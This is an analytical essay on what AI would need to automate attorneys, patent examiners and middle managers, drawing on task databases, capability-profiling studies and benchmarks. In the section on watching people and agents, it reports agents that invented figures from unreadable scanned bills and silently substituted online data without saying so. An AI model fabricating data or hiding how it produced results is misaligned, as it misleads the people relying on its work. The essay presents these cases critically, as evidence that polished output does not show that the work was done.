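# What AI would need to automate attorneys, patent examiners and middle managers, and whether that takes general intelligence

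## Jobs, tasks and abilities

Automating a professional role with artificial intelligence (AI) means that a system does all of the role's necessary work to the accepted standard, without a person redoing it or routinely checking it. AI forecasts often depend on when that will happen. For any one job, the timing depends on which abilities the job requires, how well current systems have them, and factors that have little to do with ability, such as who gets sued when the work is wrong. Attorneys, patent examiners and middle managers are useful to compare because they all spend their days reading, writing and dealing with other people, but they work for very different customers and are held accountable for the results in very different ways.

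### The three roles

Attorneys, as Americans usually call practising lawyers, work for clients. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists their typical duties as advising and representing clients, researching and interpreting the law, and preparing documents such as lawsuits, contracts and wills. The client is usually paying for an outcome, such as a lease without ruinous terms or the end of a dispute. Attorneys are personally responsible for their work. A client can sue for malpractice, a judge can impose sanctions, and the state authority that granted the attorney's licence can revoke it.

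A patent examiner decides whether an invention deserves a patent, the right to stop others from making or selling it for a period of years. Examiners are federal employees of the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO), and their main product is the office action, a written decision on an application with reasons for each rejection. To write one, the examiner works out what each patent claim covers. A claim is a numbered sentence that defines, element by element, what the applicant wants to own. The examiner then searches the prior art, which is everything made public before the application that bears on whether the invention is new. USPTO's *The Role of a Patent Examiner in the IP Community* (2025) gives the standard time allowed per application as roughly 19 to 35 hours, depending on the technology. The applicant is the immediate customer, but the duty to examine comes from the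 law reproduced in USPTO's *Statutory Authority for Examination*, which requires the office's Director to have the application examined and to issue the patent if the applicant is entitled to one. USPTO's *Actions Which Require the Attention of a Primary Examiner* lists 24 kinds of action for which a primary examiner (a senior examiner with authority to sign) is personally responsible, including allowing a patent and issuing a final rejection.

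Middle managers are harder to define, because official US statistics have no occupation of that name. The nearest match is "General and Operations Managers", which the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2018 SOC Definitions* (2017) lists under "Top Executives", a heading that poorly fits somebody with two layers of bosses. Under the definition, which the forecasting platform Metaculus reproduces in full, these managers plan, direct or coordinate operations across several departments or locations, usually through subordinate supervisors, and their duties are "too diverse and general in nature to be classified in any one functional area". A middle manager's product is a department that works, where staff know their priorities and senior management learns of problems before they get expensive. Little of what the manager writes would interest an outside buyer. The customers are senior managers and,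 more loosely, the teams below. The manager answers to a boss who can fire them, while the company generally carries the legal liability.

### From role to task to ability

Those descriptions are of roles. A role is the whole job that an employer or client pays for, including its responsibilities. A task is one piece of work within a role that produces a recognisable result, such as a contract draft or a prior-art search. Tasks require abilities, also called capabilities, such as planning or understanding other people, and many tasks require the same ones.

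Much of the research on AI and jobs starts from O*NET, a free database of occupations sponsored by the US Department of Labor. Release 31.0 covers 1,016 occupational titles and 18,838 task statements, with separate files for tasks, broader work activities and abilities. Tasks are rated by how important and how frequent they are in the occupation. A researcher can therefore start from a job title and find the abilities the job requires.

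A baker might ask an attorney to review a ten-year lease on a shop. Attorney is the role, because the baker wants someone on her side whom she can call again if the landlord becomes difficult. Reviewing the lease is a task, and it falls under one of the 22 that O*NET lists for lawyers, preparing, drafting and reviewing legal documents. *Example Career*, a West Virginia University careers page that reprints the official data, lists twelve abilities, and the review uses several of them. The attorney uses written comprehension to understand the forty-page lease. She uses deductive reasoning, the ability to apply general rules to specific problems, to work out how the state's law on repairs affects clause 14. Problem sensitivity is the ability to tell that something is wrong or likely to go wrong, which is separate from solving it. The attorney uses it to notice that no clause lets the baker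 leave if the roof fails.

Success at one of these levels does not guarantee success at the next. A system can score well on reading and reasoning and still fail to notice that a clause is missing. A system that reviews leases superbly may still be unable to replace the baker's attorney, who also has to deal with the landlord when there is a dispute. A weak ability, however, affects every task that depends on it. Poor problem sensitivity will spoil lease reviews, witness interviews and decisions about whether to settle.

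The database has limits for this purpose because it describes people. Its updates come from job incumbents and occupational experts, according to O*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance*. The twelve abilities it lists for lawyers include near vision but not keeping track of a client's story over a six-month case, perhaps because an employer can take that for granted in almost any human applicant. A machine may lack such abilities, so a capability profile for judging AI has to add the ones that are too basic to appear in a job advertisement.

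### The line between routine and non-routine work

The rule economists adopted for telling which tasks a machine could take over came from David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003). Computers of that period followed a programmer's step-by-step instructions, so they reasoned that a computer could take over a task only if somebody could write down the rules for doing it. They called such tasks routine, and examples include record-keeping and repetitive assembly. Other tasks rest on tacit knowledge, which people use well without being able to explain how. Because nobody could write rules for these tasks, humans would keep doing them, and computers would mostly help.

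"The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change" (2003) listed legal writing and managing others as examples of non-routine work, which implied that attorneys and middle managers were largely safe from automation. Patent examiners do both routine and non-routine work. They follow written rules to check that an application is complete, but mostly can't rely on such rules to judge whether a new combination of old parts would have been obvious to an engineer.

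The argument was a good one given its premise, which was that the machine has to get its rules from us. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, does not. Its developers train it to predict enormous amounts of text, and in the course of that training it picks up whatever it needs to produce a passable demand letter. Nobody ever had to set out the rules for a demand letter. Tacit knowledge is much less of a barrier where people have left behind plenty of examples of its results. (Lawyers have left a great many. A manager's quiet word with an unhappy engineer usually leaves none, which may turn out to matter.)

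The economist Daniel Susskind observes that economists have defined the limits of automation either by the nature of the task, as Autor and his co-authors did, or by the human ability it requires, often social intelligence. Machines have passed both kinds of limit. Susskind's explanation is that both approaches start from how people do the work, and a machine does not need to do it the same way. He would replace the fixed limit with "task encroachment", in which machines gradually take on more tasks in an order that nobody can predict. On this view, it makes more sense to keep measuring what current systems can do than to deduce from theory what they will never do.

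This argument seems right as a warning against confident lists of things only humans can do, and the routine/non-routine line is a strong example. It is much weaker as a forecast, because we can't work out when a particular remaining barrier will fall from the fact that earlier ones did, and Susskind himself calls the process unpredictable. He also thinks that even if machines could do everything, some paid work would remain for people, for reasons of cost, preference and morality.

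### Exposure and automation

The measurement Susskind recommends usually produces a number called exposure, which is the share of a role's tasks that AI could speed up or do. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (Dominski, Boes and Lee, 2026) is a recent and fairly careful version. Dominski, Boes and Lee found the official task statements too coarse, since a single statement about preparing tax returns covers everything from collecting the client's papers to authorising the submission. They used a language model to split 19,281 statements into 99,157 subtasks, then had models from three AI companies rate each subtask on how much time AI could save, whether AI could finish it to a professional standard without a person, and whether a person keeps an advantage because the work requires physical presence, trust, legal authority or tacit judgement.

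Averaging over a task's subtasks, weighted by the time each takes, gives three figures between 0 and 100: A for time saved, B for unaided completion and C for human advantage. The exposure score E is then

E = [A + B + (100 − C)] / 3

Suppose AI could save 80% of the time spent reviewing the baker's lease and finish 40% of the work alone, while people keep an advantage on 30% of it. The score is (80 + 40 + 70) / 3, or about 63. If AI could instead save 90% of the time but finish only 10% of the work alone, with people keeping an advantage on 10%, the score would again be about 63. In neither case does the score mean that AI can do 63% of lease reviewing. Asking AI models to rate AI is also somewhat circular, and Dominski and colleagues cite work showing that exposure scores differ substantially depending on which model produces them.

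Even a perfect measure of exposure would say little about whether a role can be automated. Imagine a lawsuit that takes an attorney 40 hours, divided equally among ten tasks:

1. interviewing the client
2. collecting the records
3. researching the law
4. estimating the odds
5. planning the strategy
6. drafting the complaint
7. drafting the motions
8. preparing the exhibits
9. negotiating with the other side
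10. arguing before the judge

If a system can do the first nine tasks to a professional standard, exposure is at least 90%, but the client still needs an attorney to appear in court. That attorney also has to know the case. If she spends 12 hours learning the file and 4 in court, the lawsuit takes her 16 hours instead of 40. A firm with a fixed number of lawsuits then needs two attorneys where it used to need five. Whether it lets the other three go depends on how many more people sue once suing gets cheaper.

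That example also overstates what AI can do alone. A task counts as exposed even if AI only speeds it up, so a role can be 90% exposed while AI finishes none of its tasks unaided. The tenth task may also be easy and still require a person. An examiner can sign an allowance in seconds, but the role needs a person as long as the rules make a primary examiner personally responsible for it.

Automating a role also means doing it without routine checking, because a machine whose every decision goes past a supervisor isn't filling the role alone. Even a flawless machine examiner would not count until the patent office trusted it enough to stop reviewing its work. This can look unfair, since human examiners are checked too. Supervisors at the USPTO review every office action that a junior examiner writes, and from fiscal year 2026 they also give a shorter review to the first substantive action on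 each application from senior examiners. But a junior whose every decision is reviewed isn't filling the role alone either.

Employment figures so far suggest that occupations can become more exposed to AI without AI replacing their workers. Comparing the first half of 2023 with the first half of 2026, Dominski and colleagues found that US occupations whose exposure rose more did not lose employment overall relative to the others. The number of workers under 30 in those occupations did fall, by about 8% for every 12 points or so of additional exposure. Unemployment among those young workers did not rise, which looks more like employers hiring fewer beginners than like layoffs. Most of the fall came from office and customer service work, and little of it from the technical occupations where AI has advanced most. The comparison does not establish that AI was the cause, as Dominski and colleagues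 say, and three years may be too short to tell.

### Two meanings of "general"

The question of whether a system could ever cover all ten tasks leads to the distinction between narrow and general AI. A narrow system is built or trained for a bounded set of tasks and cannot take on tasks far outside it. The standard example is AlphaGo, a program from the AI company DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 but could do nothing except play Go. A general system can do, or quickly learn, tasks across most kinds of cognitive work, including tasks nobody prepared it for.

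The words "do, or quickly learn" cover two properties: having a broad range of skills now and being able to acquire new ones. People who argue about general AI often have only one of these in mind. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, distinguished them in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce as much of it as they like by building in knowledge of the task or supplying unlimited practice examples. He proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into skill at tasks that are new to it. By that definition, a system could perform well at a thousand tasks and still not be very intelligent if it had needed a huge number of examples to learn each one.

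Employers routinely hire people for their ability to learn a job. The USPTO, for example, will consider an oceanography graduate for a post examining physics patents. That person starts with very little of an examiner's skill, and the office plans for this. According to USPTO's presentation, it expects an examiner on the lowest grade to produce 55% of the output of one on the standard grade, and an examiner on the highest grade to produce 145%.

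A language model tends to know more about law, physics and office politics than any new recruit, but it is much less certain to get better at a particular job over the first few months. Two people may therefore agree on every fact about a model and still disagree about whether it is general, one because it passes examinations in a dozen professions and the other because it cannot pick up a firm's habits in its second week. The dispute over whether a whole role needs general AI is ambiguous in the same way, because "general" can mean either broad knowledge or the ability to learn. Broad knowledge might be enough for a role whose work stays close to what the training data covered. The ability to learn begins to matter when the statute changes or a new boss wants everything done differently.

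## How to work out which abilities a role needs

Researchers have two main ways to work out which abilities a machine would need for a job. They can start from a list of abilities, measure how much of each one AI systems have, and ask workers which ones their jobs draw on. This can yield a detailed profile of a system that has never done the job. Researchers can also start from finished work, check whether a system can produce it, and try to trace any failure back to a missing ability, though the reason for the failure may remain unclear.

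### Measuring the abilities of AI systems

*Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* (Prunty, Tešić and colleagues, 2026) starts from 18 basic abilities drawn from psychology, including several that job descriptions leave out because nearly every adult has them. One is object permanence, the understanding that people and things continue to exist, and to matter, when out of sight.

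The next problem was to measure these abilities in a machine. An AI benchmark is a collection of test questions with known answers. Its result is usually a single percentage, which doesn't show whether a model failed questions for lack of knowledge, lack of planning or something else. Prunty and colleagues therefore took questions from 22 existing benchmarks, including medical questions, spatial puzzles and stories about who knows what, and had two language models rate how much of each ability every question demands. The scale runs from 0, where the question does not need the ability, to 5, a level that only a small minority of people would reach. For example, understanding that somebody hitting a coconut with a rock wants the food inside requires level 1 reasoning about other minds. The team discarded a few questions with invalid ratings, which left 19,535.

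The two raters were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. They agreed fairly well on 16 of the abilities but hardly at all on the other two, attention and prospective memory (remembering to do what one had planned to do). The correlations between their ratings on these two were 0.09 and −0.03, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Dropping both abilities, as the researchers did, was reasonable given such poor agreement, but it leaves a gap when assessing these three roles. An attorney who forgets a filing deadline can lose the case, and managers spend a good part of the day getting back to people as promised.

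The remaining 16 abilities still overlapped too much. Questions that need a lot of one ability often need a lot of several others, so a wrong answer does not show which one the system lacked. The researchers merged abilities that tended to occur together, leaving eight. One merged group, "action planning and simulation", combines planning a strategy, navigating through space, remembering how to do learned tasks, and imagining what might happen next. A lawsuit needs a lot of strategy and very little navigation, so a low score on this group is hard to interpret when judging whether a system could do an attorney's work.

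### From test answers to a profile

With the questions labelled, the researchers could compare what a question demands with what a system has. They call the difference the margin. For each ability that a question needs,

m = c − D

where c is the system's ability and D is the level the question demands. (The full formula multiplies D by a slope, which they set to 1.) Both are on a logarithmic scale, so each extra level makes a question about 2.7 times as difficult. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest system in the study, has an estimated 4.25 for action planning. On a question that demands level 3, its margin is +1.25. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, has an estimated 0.03, so its margin on the same question is −2.97 and it will probably fail.

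Most questions need several abilities, and the researchers had to decide how the margins combine. A plain average would let a strength fully make up for a weakness. They chose a rule that leans towards the smallest margin:

z = α − ln(average of e^(−m))

Here z determines the chance of a right answer, and α is a constant estimated from the data. Suppose that α is zero and a question needs two abilities, with margins of +2 and −2. The plain average of the margins is 0, which would give a 50% chance. The rule gives a z of about −1.3, which is a 21% chance. The stronger ability still helps, but not nearly enough to make up for the weaker one.

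Profiling a system means running this calculation backwards. The researchers know which questions the system got right and what each question demands, and they look for the ability levels that best explain those results. They first tried the method on 20 simulated systems whose abilities they had set themselves. It recovered those abilities well, with an average correlation of 0.84 between true and estimated values. This suggests that the arithmetic works, but not that real tasks combine abilities in the same way, because the simulation used the same rule that the method assumes. Prunty and colleagues leave that question to later work.

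The table gives the average for the six systems profiled (three from Google and three from OpenAI) and the figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

| Ability | What it covers | Average of six systems | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic memory | Knowing facts | 5.59 | 6.25 |
| Social cognition | Understanding others' feelings, beliefs and aims | 4.08 | 4.79 |
| Language | Communicating in words | 4.02 | 5.03 |
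| Information integration and control | Working memory, switching between tasks, judging one's own performance, spotting patterns | 3.70 | 4.90 |
| Episodic memory | Remembering previous events | 3.23 | 2.67 |
| Action planning and simulation | Planning, learned procedures, imagining outcomes, navigation | 1.99 | 4.25 |
| Instrumental reasoning | Working out how actions and objects bring about a result | 1.22 | 1.44 |
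| Object permanence | Keeping track of what is out of sight | 0.29 | 0.27 |

On average, then, planning, instrumental reasoning and object permanence are among the weak points. But in the right-hand column, Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 4.25 for planning and the next best system only 2.37, so weak planning was mostly a property of the smaller and older models. The best system was much further ahead of the rest in planning and keeping control of information than in knowledge and language. A long piece of professional work would seem to need those first two abilities most.

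GPT-4o-mini has a higher estimate for instrumental reasoning (2.05) than Gemini 3.1 Pro does, which is puzzling because it answered only 49% of all the questions correctly and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 73%. The higher estimate seems more likely to be an artefact of the method than a sign that the small model is better at working out causes and effects. In the simulations, the method recovered instrumental reasoning less accurately than any of the other seven abilities.

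Comparing two systems on one ability is also safer than comparing two abilities of one system, because the researchers defined the levels separately for each ability and do not assume that level 4 in language is as hard as level 4 in social cognition. The questions were also mostly easy. None reached level 5 on any of the eight abilities, and 97% made only level 1 or 2 demands on language. A high language score therefore shows that a system can cope with ordinary prose, but it is very weak evidence that the system could draft an indemnity clause that holds up under a hostile reading.

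### What workers said their jobs need

Judging whether a system can do a job requires knowing which abilities the job needs, as well as which the system has. To find out what jobs need, Prunty and colleagues asked workers about their own. They collected 539 questionnaires and kept 410 after removing responses from people who had not finished, had rushed, or had failed a quiz on what the abilities meant. Each person chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as checking, managing people or long-term planning. For each activity, they imagined equipping a robot helper, picked the five abilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among those abilities.

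The answers were very similar. In nearly every activity, most of the points went to planning, knowledge of facts, working memory, language and procedural memory (remembering how to do a learned task). The answers differed in which abilities came next. People who dealt with clients gave more points to understanding others, and people in warehouses gave more to spatial reasoning.

If this shared core is real, it matters for the question of general AI, because a system strong in those five abilities would have much of what it needs for many different desk jobs, and a weakness in any one of them would hold it back in nearly all. But the questionnaire itself may have produced some of the similarity. "Problem solving" and "decision making" are so broad that they ranked at or near the top in every type of work, and few employees would say that their decisions involved no planning. People are also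 poor at noticing the mental work that comes easily to them. As the researchers point out, respondents seldom picked object permanence or the ability to judge one's own performance, perhaps because people aren't conscious of using them.

The respondents came from six kinds of work: warehousing, manufacturing and repair, data and programming, administration and planning, customer service and marketing, and sales and hospitality. The survey therefore covers some of what a middle manager does, but because it included no legal work, we can at most guess by analogy about attorneys and patent examiners.

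### How abilities combine

The last step puts the two halves together in a single suitability score. Prunty and colleagues use a weighted power mean:

S = (w₁θ₁^p + w₂θ₂^p + … )^(1/p)

Each θ is the level of one ability, and each w is the share of importance workers gave that ability, so the weights add up to 1. The number p sets how far a strength can make up for a weakness. With p = 1, the formula is the ordinary weighted average. As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, which multiplies the abilities together, so a low one reduces the result more. As p falls towards minus infinity, only the weakest ability counts.

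The baker's lease shows what is at stake. Suppose that reviewing it depends 40% on reading, 30% on reasoning and 30% on noticing what is missing, and that one system has abilities of 6, 6 and 1. A second system is duller but more even, with 4 in everything. (The numbers are invented.)

| How abilities combine | System with 6, 6 and 1 | System with 4, 4 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted average (p = 1) | 4.5 | 4 |
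| Geometric mean (p = 0) | about 3.5 | 4 |
| Weakest ability only | 1 | 4 |

The uneven system is the better reviewer by the ordinary average, slightly worse by the geometric mean, and hopeless by the weakest-ability rule. Which rule suits lease review depends on whether fluent reading can compensate for failing to notice a missing clause. It mostly can't, since a review that misses the clause leaves the baker stuck with a leaking roof, however well it explains the other forty pages. For a first summary of the lease, though, the ordinary average might be about right.

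The choice of p made little difference to the study's rankings. The researchers tried values from −2 to 2, and Gemini 3.1 Pro remained the most suitable system for 17 of the 18 activities throughout. This is to be expected when one system is ahead in most of the abilities that carry weight. The choice of p therefore matters less to a firm choosing between products than to one deciding whether to do without an attorney, which needs to know whether the best product is good enough.

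The suitability score cannot be used to answer that second question, and the researchers do not claim that it can. Workers said how important each ability is to an activity, but not how much of it the activity requires. Reading might get 40% of the points for both a parking-fine appeal and a merger agreement, and the two would look equally suitable for a system that can manage only the appeal. The scores show where AI is relatively well suited, with administration and research highest on average and managing people and long-term planning near the bottom, but they do not include a threshold above which AI can do the activity.

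The formula also leaves out abilities that workers overlook. If nobody gives an ability any points, its weight is zero and it drops out, even under the weakest-ability rule. The questionnaire therefore partly defeats the researchers' aim of including abilities that people take for granted. The two abilities that the raters had made unmeasurable also dropped out, although together they had received about 7 of every 100 points from workers.

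Some of the remaining limits would make AI look worse than it is. The researchers tested the models mostly on text, without the notes, calendars and other software that people now routinely connect to them. A calendar makes up for a machine's bad memory for appointments, as it does for a person's. A machine also doesn't have to do the work the way people do. Programmers told the researchers that coding takes planning and procedural memory, but a language model may write the same program largely by recognising patterns. Stronger models than the six tested have also come out since. The method can account for all of this with new tests and new models, so it will probably still be useful after the profiles in the table are out of date.

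### Rating tasks and watching what people delegate

The alternative is to start with the work rather than the abilities. The easiest way is to go through the task statements in O*NET, the US government's occupational database, and judge which tasks AI could do. The exposure score of Dominski and colleagues takes this approach, combining ratings of time saved, independent completion and human advantage. They also had the models give the same ratings for four stages of the technology: machine learning before chatbots, chatbots, reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and agents (which take many steps towards a goal using tools such as a browser or files).

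Average exposure across occupations rose from about 12 points out of 100 at the first stage to 27, 36 and then 45 at the next three. Between the chatbot and agent stages, the share of tasks scoring 50 or more rose from 8% to 41%. The rating for independent completion, the one closest to automation, rose most with the arrival of agents. However, the ratings came from three AI models, and they differed most on how much agents added. All three sets of ratings put tasks and occupations in a similar order of exposure, so they are better evidence of which tasks are more exposed than of how much of any one task AI can now do.

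A subtler flaw is that these ratings don't separate the technology's abilities from limits on its use. For time saved and independent completion, each model answered twice, once for the technology alone and once allowing for economic, regulatory and organisational constraints. Dominski and colleagues kept the more conservative answer. The rating for human advantage also mixes legal authority with tacit judgement. This makes sense for predicting employment, but if signing a patent allowance gets a low score, a reader can't tell whether the machine lacks the judgement or only the authority.

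Ratings are also opinions about what AI could do, so some researchers look instead for evidence that people have handed work over to it. In *Who Delegates to AI?*, Lee, Cheon and Kim (2026) distinguish four layers: what AI is capable of, what commercial tools make available, what workers actually use, and what they delegate by building it into a standing procedure. To measure delegation, they collected about 888,000 instruction files that people had written for AI agents and posted on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They measured how closely each file's description resembled the O*NET task statements.

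Delegation followed technical capability more closely than everyday chatbot use. This seems reasonable, since writing instructions for an agent takes effort and few people would bother if the agent couldn't do the job. But among occupations that normally require a master's degree or more, delegation declined as pay rose. The work may be hard to specify in advance, or senior professionals may be able to decide how fast anyone codifies what they do. Lee and colleagues can't yet tell these explanations apart. Their sample, drawn from people who publish agent instructions on GitHub, also leans heavily towards technically minded early adopters and probably includes few litigators. Low delegation is therefore weak evidence that AI lacks the abilities a profession needs.

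### Watching people and agents do the same task

A more direct test is to give people and machines the same work and record what each does. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) set 16 computer tasks, such as matching invoices, analysing attendance records and designing a company's web page. They hired three professionals for each task and ran the same four agents on every task, which gave 48 human recordings and 64 agent recordings. They used a language model to turn the recorded clicks and keystrokes into a readable sequence of steps, so that they could compare how people and agents worked.

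People and agents went through broadly the same steps, with 83% of them matching, but carried them out very differently. The agents wrote computer programs for nearly everything, including visual design, while people worked on screen with spreadsheets, drawing tools and slides. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88% less time. The agents whose costs could be estimated cost between $0.94 and $2.39 a task, compared with an average of $24.79 for a person.

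The agents' work was also worse, with success rates 32 to 50 percentage points below the human ones. One agent could not read the figures in scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered a tidy spreadsheet without mentioning the problem. Another had trouble extracting figures from the company reports it had been given, and searched online for different ones without saying so. These were agents of 2025, built on models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and their scores are now out of date. The invented data still shows why a finished-looking product is poor evidence that the work behind it was done.

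The recordings also let the researchers see which ability was missing. One agent, Manus, failed some data-analysis tasks because it got stuck looking for the files. Someone who saw only its scores would have concluded that it was weak at data analysis. When a person found the files first, the agent did the analysis correctly, and the job took 69% less time than it took a person working alone. As in the 6, 6 and 1 example, a weakness that looked trivial decided the result. This suggests a way to find bottleneck abilities, the ones whose weakness limits the result however strong the others are. A person can do the step the AI seems to be failing at and see whether the AI then completes the rest of the task.

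Some of the workers used AI tools themselves. Those who got help with particular steps worked about 24% faster than colleagues without AI, while those who handed over the whole task were about 18% slower, partly because they spent time checking and fixing the output. The second figure is weak evidence because, judging by the percentages the study reports, it comes from about three recordings.

For attorneys and managers, the most important fact about this experiment is that it left out communication and decision-making, which arguably make up a middle manager's job. Wang and colleagues sorted the tasks in O*NET by the skills they involve. They found five kinds of skill that end in a product (data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design) and these two, which organise work between people. They kept only the first five because they wanted to study agents working alone. They estimate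 that those five skills affect 72% of the daily tasks in 287 computer-using occupations.

### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

Two larger tests from 2025 also judge finished work, and at their launch they gave almost opposite impressions of the same generation of AI.

OpenAI built GDPval from the work of 44 occupations, including lawyers and general and operations managers, in the sectors that contribute most to US economic output. Experienced professionals based the tasks on work they had done, and a typical task would take a person about seven hours. The AI model gets a written request, often with reference files, and produces work such as a memo, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. Other professionals from the same occupation then compare its version with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. At launch, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert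 in just under half of the comparisons.

A month later, the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index. It consists of 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to complete, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio production and game development. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. Evaluators compare the AI's version with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's. The best agent at launch was again Manus, which succeeded on 2.5% of the projects.

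Developers have released much stronger systems since, so neither score reflects what AI can do in late 2026. The gap between the scores still matters because it comes mostly from how the tests were designed.

Much of the difference comes from the type of work. The tasks in GDPval mostly involve writing office documents, and models have learned from an enormous amount of such text. A freelancer's client may want a 3D model or an edited video, which a system has to produce with specialist software and then check by looking or listening. A system with weak vision can therefore ruin an animation even if it can write a good memo.

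The projects are also longer and have more parts that all need to work. Suppose a project has ten parts and a system gets each one right 70% of the time. If the parts fail independently, the system gets the whole project right only 2.8% of the time (0.7^10). The same system could therefore score 70% on a test of single parts and about 3% on a test of whole projects. This calculation illustrates the effect of having many parts and is not an account of what happened in either test.

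The scores also depend on what graders are asked. A GDPval grader chooses between an AI's version and a human's, so the result depends on the quality of both. The grader can prefer a clear memo with a small mistake to a muddled one with none, so GDPval's scoring behaves more like the average in the lease example. The Remote Labor Index's scoring behaves more like the weakest-ability rule, because a building plan with a missing staircase is of no use to the client who paid for it, even if the rest is beautifully drawn.

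Most of an attorney's or examiner's written work resembles the tasks in GDPval, but the standard it must meet is often closer to that of the Remote Labor Index, because one invented precedent or overlooked document can make otherwise excellent work unacceptable. A high GDPval score is therefore good evidence that a system can draft, but much weaker evidence that someone could send the draft out without reading it.

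In both tests, the system also gets a job that somebody else has already defined. It receives a written request with the files attached, and its work ends when it delivers an answer. This format could cover reviewing the baker's lease, but not finding out that she plans to install a two-tonne oven, which the lease may not allow, or phoning the landlord afterwards.

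## What an attorney's work demands

Handling one dispute from the first meeting to the end takes most of the abilities an attorney needs. Suppose the baker from the lease example buys a two-tonne oven. It arrives seven weeks late and never holds its temperature, so she refuses to pay the last $60,000 of the price. The supplier sues for the money. The baker thinks the supplier owes her $90,000 for lost sales.

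| Step | What the attorney starts with | Abilities it mostly uses |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the facts | The baker's story, the contract, a few hundred emails | Questioning, understanding people, noticing gaps |
| Spotting the issues | The facts | Legal knowledge, problem sensitivity |
| Finding authority | The issues and a legal database | Searching, judging relevance, admitting that nothing fits |
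| Applying it | Authority and facts | Deductive reasoning, working memory |
| Drafting | The analysis | Writing, completeness |
| Advising | The analysis, the baker's finances and her nerves | Estimating odds, explaining, understanding people |
| Negotiating | The baker's limits and guesses about the supplier's | Strategy, holding a position |
| Appearing in court | The whole file and a judge's questions | Speaking, quick recall |
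| Deadlines and confidentiality, throughout | Court rules and the client's secrets | Remembering to act, discretion |

### Getting the facts

The baker doesn't mention that when the supplier's salesman rang to apologise for the delay, she told him not to worry about it. To her it was only politeness, but a court might decide that she had given up her right to complain about late delivery. A good attorney knows what the other side will look for, so she asks whether the baker spoke to anyone at the supplier after the deadline passed, and she asks in a way that doesn't make the baker defensive.

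APEX-Agents and Harvey LAB are the two benchmarks closest to an attorney's office work. Like GDPval's, their tasks start after the conversation with the client, so the AI has no client to question.

APEX-Agents now tests a related ability, which is noticing that the instructions are incomplete and looking for the rest. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that have one right answer only after the agent finds a preference recorded in the emails or other files. The instructions include a warning that such information may be there. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93.1% of its runs. Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol searched in only about 15%, although Kimi K3 gained more from searching than any other model. Those two models apparently understood the information well enough when they had it, but mostly failed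 to look for it. Finding an email is also easier than finding out about a phone call that the client hasn't mentioned.

Clients bring wrong ideas about the law as well as incomplete facts. The baker may say that late delivery made the whole contract void. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) warns that a model may accept such a premise and build its answer on it. The paper describes this as the likely result when people without lawyers use chatbots, but does not measure how often it happens.

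### Spotting the issues, and the bar exam

Once the attorney knows about the phone call, she can list the legal issues, such as whether the call waived the deadline, whether the baker complained about the temperature soon enough, and whether a clause on page nine rules out claims for lost sales. The bar exam, which most American attorneys must pass to get a licence, tests this skill with invented stories that contain hidden legal problems.

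In March 2023, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The score was 297 out of 400, which, as Tech Brew (2024) reported, was high enough to pass in every jurisdiction. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, accepted that score for the sake of argument and disputed the ranking. The 90th-percentile figure came close to being right only in comparison with people who had sat the Illinois exam in February, and many of them were retaking it after failing in July. Compared with a recent July group, GPT-4 came out at about the 69th percentile overall and the 48th on the essays. The researchers who first put GPT-4 through the exam rejected that conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*

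Neither percentile could show whether GPT-4 could practise law, because the exam, like a job description, leaves out abilities that almost every adult has. The exam also supplies every relevant fact, so the examinee doesn't have to discover the phone call. Passing was good evidence that GPT-4 knew a lot of law and could apply it to neatly presented facts. Its weaker result on essays was a fair hint of what came later, since writing an essay is closer to an attorney's work than answering multiple-choice questions.

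### Finding authority

The attorney now needs authority, meaning statutes and earlier court decisions that support her argument. Ideally she finds a decision from her own state in which a buyer's friendly remark did not waive a deadline. She also needs to know if no such decision exists.

A language model that has learned what citations look like can write one for a case that never happened, which is a notorious weakness in legal work. The main remedy is retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system searches a database of real documents and writes its answer from what it finds. Some vendors promised that this would end the problem. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh and Surani, 2024), the first preregistered test of such products, found that research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, though they did better than GPT-4 on its own.

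For a later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, three legal research products, ChatGPT and a group of lawyers working without generative AI answered 200 questions on US law. LawSites (2025) reported that the AI products scored within a few points of each other, and that they got 79% to 81% on accuracy, compared with 71% for the lawyers. *AI Tools Surpass Lawyers in Legal Research Accuracy, Vals Report Finds* lists questions involving more than one state's law, which often come up in private practice, among those that gave the tools trouble.

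The result is decent evidence that AI can match an ordinary lawyer at answering a clearly stated research question, but weaker evidence about the market as a whole. Several of the best-known vendors did not take part, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but kept its results private. The figures also can't show how far hallucination has fallen since 2024, because accuracy and hallucination are different measures.

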